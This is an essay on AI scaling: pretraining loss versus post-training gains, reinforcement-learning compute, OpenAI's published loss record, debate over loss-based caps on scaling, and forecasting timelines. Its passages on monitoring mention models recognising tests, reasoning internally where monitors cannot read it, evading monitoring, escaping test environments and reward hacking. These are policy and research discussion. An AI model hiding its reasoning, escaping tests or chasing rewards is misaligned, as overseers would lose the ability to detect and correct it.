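L is the pretraining loss, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The slope g is the improvement from each tenfold increase in C.

Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the rank correlation between loss and score strengthened from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning to 0.99 at 10²⁰. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.84, while the rate of improvement depended less on model size. A 1-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in mathematics, at 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens.

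*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage neither grew much nor disappeared. The study pretrained models on educational web pages, gave them all the same extra training on mathematics, and then applied the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The scores below are averages on mathematics problems, with one attempt per problem.

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Score before reinforcement learning | Score after | Gain in points |
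|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1% | 18.0% | 5.9 |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8% | 17.5% | 4.7 |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1% | 20.1% | 6.0 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3% | 15.7% | 4.4 |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0% | 27.8% | 5.8 |

Reinforcement learning added 4 to 6 points to every model, and the best base model still scored highest afterward. But increasing the small model's web text from 80 billion to 320 billion tokens raised its final score by only about 2 points. The contrast with chess probably comes from the pretraining data. Human games closely resemble chess puzzles, whereas most educational web pages have little to do with solving equations, so a lower loss on them does not necessarily mean a model is better at math.

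Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found more direct evidence that the type of text matters. They applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model and found that it could raise accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. This result excludes some runs on early checkpoints that failed to improve. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the small one both before and after reinforcement learning but gained no more from it. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the small model's pretraining produced a much larger gain. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that, at equal compute, adding a bridging stage of training on relevant data beat reinforcement learning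 alone by 10.8% on hard, unfamiliar tasks.

Differences between developers' base models also persist after post-training. Tan and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and Meta's Llama 3 models. The largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, scored about 59% on held-out mathematics problems, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored about 50%. Larger Qwen models learned more per unit of compute, but this advantage leveled off beyond 32 billion parameters.

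The strongest evidence against relying on loss comes from ordinary fine-tuning. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed in training objective or data. In 62 to 67% of pairs, depending on the task, the version with the better perplexity did worse after fine-tuning, so choosing by perplexity was worse than chance. Many of the versions had trained partly by filling gaps in text, a task that seems to help fine-tuning but that next-token perplexity doesn't measure. The result is a reason for caution when developers change both the training objective and the data, as Magic did, but it is little evidence about a new optimiser.

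None of these groups tested a new optimiser or architecture on its own. Shen and colleagues lowered the loss by adding parameters or text, but a more efficient recipe can lower it without adding either. If their chess models learned faster because they had seen more games, a developer who reached the same loss with fewer games would get the higher starting point but might not get the steeper slope.

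### How far reinforcement learning can scale

Scores in reinforcement learning can't rise forever. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on experiments and described the results with the curve

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 chip-hours. The score is 24% after 1,000 chip-hours, 40% after 10,000, 56% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds only about 3 points.

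The ceiling depends on the recipe and the base model. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% by computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision. The old recipe would not reach 61% with any amount of compute, so the improvement has no finite compute multiplier at that score. A larger base model also had a higher ceiling.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University who studies AI scaling, argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning needs enormous increases in compute for each gain. He cited two OpenAI charts of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics contest. A hundredfold increase in run-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Going from 20% to 80% through training alone would therefore take about 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3, the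 next model in the series, was roughly consistent with this, as the score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Earlier estimates found that increasing pretraining compute 100-fold, the step between GPT generations, improves a model about as much as increasing run-time compute 1,000-fold. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten as run-time compute for the same gain, so matching one GPT generation would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

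Ord argues that the early gains from reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because developers had been using so little of it. Increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold, from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, as a chart from xAI suggested they were for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

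Epoch AI was much more favourable about early reasoning methods, concluding that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. The two disagree partly because Epoch AI credits post-training with the gains from the longer answers it makes possible, while Ord counts the compute for those answers separately. Ord's exchange rate also rests mainly on one mathematics contest and on charts from which OpenAI had removed the compute values. It assumes a fixed training recipe, but Khatri and colleagues raised the performance ceiling by changing theirs, and the slope in the chess experiments varied with the base model.

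The millionfold figure also extends far beyond what anyone has tested. Khatri and colleagues predicted their longest run from its first half. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that such forecasts are reliable in mathematics up to about twice the compute used to fit them, and less reliable in coding and planning.

Some of Ord's readers objected to his related claim that pretraining had stalled, pointing out that GPT-4.5 scored far higher than GPT-4 on a software engineering benchmark. Ord replied that he accepted the scaling law for loss but doubted that each tenfold increase in scale still brought as much practical benefit as before.

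Overall progress has not slowed the way his argument might suggest. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its capabilities index has risen steadily by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But better pretraining and longer answers also contributed to that rise, so it does not show that reinforcement learning itself scales well.

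If reinforcement learning takes a growing share of training compute, a pretraining efficiency gain saves a smaller share of the total. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. A tenfold reduction in its pretraining compute would have cut the total by a factor of 7.5. If compute were split equally between the two stages, the same reduction would cut the total by a factor of only 1.8, unless the developer used the better base model to shorten the reinforcement learning.

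### Counting the compute used to answer

Training costs alone are a poor basis for comparing a model that reasons at length with one that doesn't. A fuller count is

total compute = training compute + (number of answers × 2 × N × tokens per answer)

where N is the number of active parameters. Suppose two models with 100 billion active parameters score equally well. One took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and answers in 500 tokens. The other took a tenth as much but needs 7,500 tokens, which is within the range of increases that Ho and Berg report for extended thinking. The second model saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training and uses 1.4 × 10¹⁵ more for each answer, so the saving is gone after about 6.4 billion answers. A service that handles a billion questions a day would reach that point within a week.

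If the second model were a smaller reasoning model with 32 billion active parameters, it would keep its advantage for about 24 billion answers, which gives developers another reason to apply heavy reinforcement learning to models of moderate size. However, the formula underestimates the compute needed for long answers because it leaves out the work of relating each new token to all the earlier ones, which grows as the answer gets longer.

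Scher's catch-up rate excludes this run-time compute. A commenter on his post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, objected that later models are more likely to have had reasoning training, and the reply was that this might indeed make the comparison improper. The training figure may still be the right one for estimating how cheaply a developer can first reach a dangerous capability, since a few long answers cost little to generate, but a company that serves millions of users needs to count both training and run-time compute.

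## OpenAI's published record of pretraining loss

Developers usually keep the losses of their base models secret, so outsiders judge pretraining mostly from finished models, whose scores also reflect post-training. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its losses going back to GPT-3.5 in an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He argues that loss will remain informative as benchmarks become outdated, and that developers should use it to set common limits on how far they go. For most of the period the record covers, however, loss barely changed while the models became far more capable.

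### What the numbers measure

Hindustan Times reports that the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code, which the company kept out of training. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies most on these numbers to gauge its pretraining. He warns that the same test would measure GPT-2 and GPT-3 poorly because of their training data.

He objects to benchmarks because they don't last. GPT-4, for example, had largely saturated the tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) avoids this problem, so it is a stronger alternative to loss than any single test.

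Pachocki's text gives approximate loss values for only a few models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), gives more. Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Microsoft supplied one more value by running its own base model on OpenAI's test text.

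| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Not given |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 125.8 (Epoch AI's index) |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 (Anthropic's version) |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 (Anthropic's version) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 (Anthropic's version) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 (Anthropic's version) |
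| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | Not given |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Not given |

The typical (geometric mean) probability that a model assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% in the first row of the table to 47% in the last.

### A flat stretch and a steep fall

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's losses by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Progress in the first period was less steady than the first line suggests. GPT-4's loss was about 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, a drop that would take three and a half years at the first line's rate. Loss then hardly changed for a long time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (*OpenAI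 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026) sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model, whose loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, released in 2026.

Over the same stretch, the ECI rose by 26 to 28 points. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0, with an interval of 149 to 157, and another edition of the index gives 153.8. Kaplan's figures indicate that much of the rise came from reasoning training, which OpenAI added between GPT-4o and o3. Between those two models, loss fell by 0.002 and the capability score rose by 22 points. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, likewise had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. In those years, a developer's loss was a very poor guide to how much its finished models were improving.

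Pretraining still mattered. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without extended reasoning, so comparing them is fairer than comparing GPT-4o with o3. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its score was 10 points higher, though it came out nine months later and may have had better post-training.

Since GPT-5.3, loss and capability have improved together. GPT-6 Astra scores about 167 on the ECI, 13 to 15 points above GPT-5.2 after less than nine months. This fits the view that lower loss brings more capability, but post-training was changing too, and capability sped up less than the decline in loss. Loss fell seven times faster than before, while the index rose 14 to 25 points a year, given the uncertainty in GPT-5.2's score, compared with a trend of about 14 since the first reasoning models. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding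 year and a half, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

A given reduction in loss did not bring the same gain in capability in both periods. At the rate seen between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.82 would add 29 points to the index, about twice the rise from GPT-5.2 to Astra. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as loss approaches its floor. So far, however, the index rose much more per unit of loss reduction in the early years than in 2026, mainly because post-training produced the early gains.

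### More compute or a better recipe

The record cannot show how much more efficient OpenAI's pretraining has become, because loss depends only on effective compute. Tripling compute lowers loss by the same amount as tripling efficiency.

Even the growth in effective compute is uncertain, because nobody knows the floor for this text, meaning the lowest loss any model could reach on it. If the scaling law's exponent is 0.15, a fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 takes 6 times the effective compute with a floor of 0.3, 18 times with a floor of 0.5 and 66 times with a floor of 0.6. If the true multiple is 18, OpenAI could have used 18 times the compute with an unchanged recipe, or 6 times the compute with a recipe three times as efficient.

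A flat loss across models is just as ambiguous, because a developer could have made its recipe three times as efficient and then trained with a third of the compute. OpenAI probably did some of this, since GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Continuing to scale up GPT models as before would have required a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which he estimates would have occupied at least 200,000 of those chips, and OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments.

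Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research to a model codenamed Spud, around March 2026. In this account, OpenAI then used its spare capacity for larger runs, and GPT-6.2 followed five or six months after Spud. The commenter considers this the default explanation and criticises METR for omitting it.

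If that account is right, OpenAI released several years of progress at once, and neither of METR's two slopes matches the underlying pace. Since GPT-4, loss has fallen by an average of about 0.04 a year.

Compute figures for each model would help settle the matter. Microsoft's model is the only one in the table for which the amount of hardware is public. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2, apparently the same model, on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Microsoft puts the model's loss in the same range as that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so if OpenAI published Sol's training compute, outsiders could roughly calculate how many times more compute one company's recipe needs than the other's to reach a similar loss.

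### Matching abilities to losses afterwards

Pachocki associates each level of loss with new abilities. GPT-3.5, at 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at 0.91, could use step-by-step reasoning productively. Below 0.8, models became formidable at cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and it began getting groundbreaking results when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

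He acknowledges that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point in reply to the essay. Abilities could be matched just as neatly to anything that moved steadily in one direction over those years, including the date, with conversation in 2022, reasoning in 2023 and research mathematics in 2026. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematical results but asks how much of the correlation comes from everything improving over time.

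An ability's position on the list also depends on when a developer worked on it. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 reasons far better. If OpenAI had developed reasoning training two years later, its first strong reasoning model might have had a loss of 0.8, and 0.8 would now look like the threshold for reasoning.

Pachocki's one prediction is that further transformative capabilities will arrive at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 50%. He doesn't know what the capabilities will be, so almost any impressive result would seem to confirm the prediction. A better test would use Microsoft's MAI-2 Base. If loss determines what post-training can draw out, that model should perform about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol after equivalent post-training, and researchers could record that prediction before running the tests.

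### Possible faults in the measurement

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. The new tokenizer tends to cut text into longer pieces, which raises the loss per token. If its tokens were 3% longer on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.878 on the old scale, and the uncorrected figures would leave out an improvement almost as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. Loss may therefore have fallen more during the flat stretch than the published figures show. The tokenizer change cannot explain the fall in 2026, however, because it happened in 2024.

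Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. The small size affects comparisons between models less than it affects individual values, because an unusually hard file raises every model's loss. The set's narrow focus on code is a bigger problem. If OpenAI's 2026 models trained on much more code, their loss on code would fall faster than their loss on other text. The same would happen if they trained on later versions of the programs in the test set, which would contain many of the same lines.

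Microsoft's model reached a loss of 0.819 on the same text, far below GPT-4.5's, which is some evidence that the low losses of OpenAI's newest models are not an artefact peculiar to OpenAI. This evidence is only partly independent, because Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property and may have trained its model on similar material. OpenAI could address most of these doubts by publishing the same models' losses on prose, scientific papers and public code written after their training ended.

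### Comparing laboratories

Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because OpenAI let it use the test set and the two companies share a tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, calls this access a special case. He suggests that other developers may have to report bits per byte, which largely removes the effect of the tokenizer, and that the industry will need different test sets.

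Differences in training data are harder to remove. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures perplexity separately on many kinds of text, because a model that fits one kind well may not fit others well. Patel and Han compared benchmark scores instead of loss for the same reason. Magic's multiplier over DeepSeek V4 Pro varied sixfold depending on the test text.

Pachocki concedes that developers train on different mixtures and use different test sets, but believes they can find ways to compare base models if they commit to transparency. A shared standard would probably need several kinds of text, and developers would have to agree on how to weight them. A company that specialises in code would have an incentive to give code a low weight if the result determines when it must stop.

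### A limit on loss

In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until developers agreed on shared safety standards. The November essay proposes a way to define such a standard.

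Developers would agree on a first limit, using perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models check the reasoning that a model writes out. Each later limit would have its own condition. He also wants developers to agree in advance on how to evaluate models between 0.68 and 0.70 and how to challenge the arguments that these models are safe. He expects current methods of auditing alignment to work less well in that range, and models to recognise more often that they are being tested. At METR's 2026 rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months.

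The best argument for limiting loss instead of compute is that a compute limit weakens as training recipes improve. Suppose a rule caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP and efficiency triples every year. After two years, a developer who obeys the rule can train a model that would originally have needed 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A loss limit doesn't weaken this way, because loss depends on effective compute. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus makes this argument in a personal capacity, but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would not have affected most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, which used less compute than that, according to IT之家, citing Kaplan's article.

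But a compute limit is easier to enforce. A developer knows how much compute a run will use before it starts, and an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and how many days they ran. To check a loss, an inspector would need access to the base model and a test text that no developer had trained on.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it to set a limit. The most important is that developers can raise a model's capability through reinforcement learning without changing its loss, a weakness that Pachocki acknowledges. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5, which has a capability score of 137, but allowed o3, which has a score of 149.

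Kaplan also warns that people tend to manipulate a measure once it becomes a target. A developer could train on less text that resembles the test, which would raise the measured loss but leave most other abilities intact. It could also adjust weight decay, since some base models with higher loss did better after fine-tuning in experiments by Han and colleagues. If a rule limits only pretraining, developers may put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores or develop unintended aims.

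As alternatives, Kaplan recommends a combination of measures:

- capability benchmarks such as the ECI, applied after post-training
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- tracking how much AI speeds up AI research
- outside auditors who work inside the companies
- a delay before a developer uses its newest model internally to build the next one

Pachocki's proposal also allows for other measurements, so the two disagree mainly about how much loss should count. Kaplan grants that a more strongly pretrained model can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor could read it, which strengthens the case for including loss. Loss may therefore be more useful as a warning that monitoring is about to get harder than as a measure of overall capability. Kaplan still expects developers to be able to catch specific misconduct, such as a model escaping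 its test environment, if they make the monitoring models stronger as the monitored models grow.

Many people who doubted the limit still welcomed the data. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for many schemes to slow development, and Suleyman committed Microsoft to sharing its pretraining progress on a common test set. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin urged Anthropic to release its own figures whether or not it thought loss was a good basis for limits. Mowshowitz thought securities rules might prevent Anthropic from doing so until 14 December because it had recently listed its shares. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on 4 December.

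Hindustan Times questions whether rival laboratories and developers of open-weight models would accept a shared cap. Open models would also make a cap harder to enforce, because anyone with enough chips can continue pretraining a published base model. A developer could stop just short of the cap and release the weights, and someone else could then train the model past it.

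## What efficiency gains imply for forecasts

Forecasters use the rate of efficiency gains to estimate when AI will reach a given capability, how long a halt in compute growth would delay it, and whether AI systems that do their own research would bring it sooner. The same rate can matter a lot in one estimate and little in another, depending mainly on how training compute changes in the meantime.

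### From growth rates to a date

The standard calculation multiplies the yearly growth in training compute by the yearly growth in efficiency to get the yearly growth in effective compute. If a target needs M times today's effective compute, the wait is

years = ln M / ln(compute growth × efficiency growth)

Suppose reaching the target takes a million times more effective compute, which is three of the hundredfold steps in compute that used to separate whole-numbered GPT generations. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and reaches the target in 5.1 years. The table shows how long it would take at other rates, including both ends of Anson Ho's 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year.

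| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 2× a year | Compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.0 years | 10.0 years | 19.9 years |
| 3× | 5.1 years | 7.7 years | 12.6 years |
| 10× | 3.5 years | 4.6 years | 6.0 years |
| 50× | 2.5 years | 3.0 years | 3.5 years |

Assuming an efficiency rate of 10× instead of 3× moves the forecast date by only 1.6 years if compute grows fast, but by 6.6 years if compute is frozen. The efficiency rate therefore matters most for predicting what a pause in compute growth would achieve.

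Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives a real example of the calculation. The post estimates that training compute will grow 3.5-fold a year, down from 4.5-fold in the past, and that efficiency, including post-training gains, is growing 4.5-fold a year. The product is about 16-fold a year, almost the same as in the example above, although both inputs differ. The efficiency figure is an admitted guess, based on how much recent models improved and how much of that improvement seemed to be explained by extra compute.

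Compute growth may also stop partway. Redwood Research expects it to slow by around 2029, as investment runs short or AI chips take up most of the world's chip-making capacity. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year for three years and then stops growing. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute is 3,375 times higher after those three years, and the remaining 296-fold increase takes another 5.2 years, for a total of 8.2 years. If efficiency instead grows tenfold each year, the total is 3.9 years.

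### If compute stops growing

The last column of the table assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate even if nobody could train a larger model. Scale-dependent gains break this assumption, because their multipliers stop growing when compute does. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the problem with two simple models of capability:

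capability = A × T

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100 and A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000 in both models. If A then rises to 1,000, capability reaches 100,000 in the first model but stays at 10,000 in the second, where the better algorithms need more compute to work.

That case is deliberately extreme. In a milder one, efficiency appears to triple every year, but part of the gain comes from a recipe whose multiplier grows in proportion to C^0.39, as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did in small experiments. Fivefold annual growth in compute then raises the multiplier by a factor of 1.87 a year with no new ideas, and improvements to the recipe supply only the remaining factor of 1.6. As long as compute keeps growing, the million-fold target is still 5.1 years away. If compute freezes,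 reaching it takes 29 years instead of the 12.6 implied by annual tripling. If the measured gain is 10× a year, the same correction lengthens the wait with compute frozen from 6.0 years to 8.2.

The size of this correction is very uncertain. The exponent of 0.39 comes from tiny models and describes a change the field made years ago. Current improvements may depend less on scale. For the growing models that Chen and colleagues tested, the multiplier rose by about 11 or 12% with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the wait if compute were frozen would rise only from 12.6 years to about 13.5.

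Researchers might also change which algorithms they look for. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected to have more compute. Under a lasting limit on compute, they could concentrate on getting more from runs of a fixed size, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The NanoGPT speedrun shows that progress at a fixed model size is possible, though its rate of about 1.6 times a year is well below most estimates for the whole field.

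### Counting the same gain twice

Many forecasters extend a trend in results, such as the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or in METR's time horizons. Developers trained each model in these trends with the best recipe they had at the time, so the slope already includes past efficiency gains. Adding a threefold yearly gain to the extended trend counts that gain twice. A newly announced gain should bring the forecast date forward only if it is larger than the gain the trend already implied.

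Suppose a developer has a new recipe ten times as efficient as the best one a year ago, and also has five times the compute. To compare this with the trend, a forecaster needs to know how much capability rises with compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of 6.5 index points per unit of ln(compute), from a regression across many models. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the index, compared Llama models within the same family and found a slope of 0.168 on its own scale.

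| | Published index | Scale of the 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rise in the trend | 14 points | 0.55 units |
| Part due to fivefold growth in compute | 10.5 points | 0.27 units |
| Part left for efficiency | 3.5 points | 0.28 units |
| Yearly efficiency gain that this implies | 1.7× | 5.3× |
| Value of a tenfold efficiency gain | 15.0 points | 0.39 units |
| Excess over the trend | 11.4 points | 0.11 units |
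| Time by which the forecast moves forward | 10 months | 2 months |

A forecaster who added the whole tenfold gain to the trend would move the date forward by 13 months on the published index or 8 months on the study's scale. The correct shift is smaller in both cases, but how much smaller depends on which slope is used. The slope of 6.5 is probably too high, because a regression across many models attributes some of the gains from better recipes to compute. The within-family slope avoids this bias, so a shift of about two months is more believable, though it is based on only one company's models.

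Even that shift applies only if the gain is measured against the best earlier recipe, and Meta's tenfold claim for Muse Spark was not. Magic put Meta's gain over Kimi K2, a model nine months older, at only 3.3-fold. At a steady rate, that is 4.9-fold in a year, close to the 5.3-fold in the right-hand column, so Meta's claim should hardly have changed a forecast of the best available model.

If a gain exceeds the trend, the forecaster must also decide whether it will happen again. Suppose a target is 42 points away on the published index, or three years at the usual 14 points a year. A one-time gain of 11.4 points above the trend shortens the wait to 2.2 years. If gains that far above the trend come every year, the index rises 25.4 points a year and the wait is 1.7 years. One announcement supports the 2.2-year forecast, but a developer would have to repeat the gain to support the 1.7-year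 forecast.

Forecasters can discount new methods too much on the grounds that the trend already includes them. In May 2025 Redwood Research noted that METR's time horizons had followed a surprisingly smooth trend even as the main source of progress moved from pretraining towards reinforcement learning. But Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* identifies a bend in the same trend around 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and later estimates of the doubling time are shorter than the long-run trend's seven months. Most improvements keep a trend going, but a few make it steeper, and the best evidence that one has done so is the scores of several finished models.

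### The biological-anchors forecast

A wrong efficiency estimate can distort a forecast more when the forecast starts from compute instead of a trend in results. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors report. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy, based on comparisons with the human brain and biological evolution. She then estimated how fast effective compute would grow from the level of GPT-3, and projected that it would reach the required amount in the early 2050s.

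Cotra based her estimate of efficiency gains mainly on an OpenAI study of image classifiers. In 2019, the most efficient classifier needed 44 times less training compute to match AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012. The compute required had therefore halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could optimise directly for an image benchmark, but nobody yet had a transformative model to optimise. She also warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the forecast.

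Astral Codex Ten puts Cotra's assumed efficiency gain at about 1.3 times a year, which halves the compute needed for a given result every 32 months. Tom Davidson's 2023 update added the effect of AI speeding up its own development and moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox compared both forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's figures put the growth at 10.7-fold. Compute itself grew 3.6-fold, and efficiency improved 3.0-fold. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030.

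A simplified version shows which input mattered most. Astral Codex Ten describes the distance to the target as about twelve orders of magnitude. If growth rates stay constant, the waits from 2020 are:

| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to gain a factor of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Original compute and efficiency | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| Corrected compute only | 4.7× | 17.9 |
| Corrected efficiency only | 8.3× | 13.1 |
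| Both corrected | 10.7× | 11.7 |

Correcting efficiency alone removes 8.5 of the 9.9 years between the first and last rows. The image study misled Cotra partly because matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019, and progress on harder targets has been faster.

The revised date needs as much caution as the original. It assumes a 3.0-fold gain, which is the central estimate of a study that covers pretraining up to 2023. With a tenfold gain, the simplified calculation would give 7.7 years and a date around 2028. Astral Codex Ten observes that 2030 matches current opinion, but agreement between forecasts doesn't show that either is right. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the original model for treating inputs such as efficiency as single numbers. Using a range for each input would have given more weight to early dates, which Cotra's model gave less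 than a 10% chance.

### Time horizons and missing data

Some forecasters now define their target by the length of task an AI can complete, or its time horizon. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a time horizon as the requirement for AI to begin serious recursive self-improvement. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group currently guesses that the required horizon is between a few weeks and a few months.

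Suppose the best models can do tasks that take a person eight hours, and that the required time horizon is 120 to 500 working hours, or roughly three weeks to three months. The horizon must then double about four to six times. This takes 2.3 to 3.5 years at seven months per doubling, or 1.4 to 2.1 years at the more recent estimate of 131 days. The calculation doesn't add efficiency gains separately because the doubling time already includes them. But the required horizon is uncertain, and Astral Codex Ten warns that a few weeks of real work might correspond to a very different value on METR's scale.

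To forecast what would happen if compute growth slowed, a forecaster needs data on how time horizons depend on compute, not just a trend in horizons. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined records for 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026 and found that only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight systems had compute estimates but no horizons. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had horizons, but 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed system in the sample released in 2026.

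Costa chose the systems for this analysis and does not claim the list is complete, so other models might add a few more pairs. But the gaps are not random, because companies stopped disclosing compute as their models became more capable and more commercially valuable. The relation among older models may therefore not hold for new ones. A straight line can also fit seven systems well without showing whether compute, better recipes or longer answers caused the improvement.

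Forecasters can also mistake a change in the test for an acceleration in progress if they join scores from different versions without adjusting for the change. Costa compared seven systems that METR had scored with both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its test. On a logarithmic scale, the new scores rose 1.21 times as fast as the old ones, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A seven-month doubling time on the old version would therefore become 5.8 months on the new one, even though the models were the same.

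### When AI does the research

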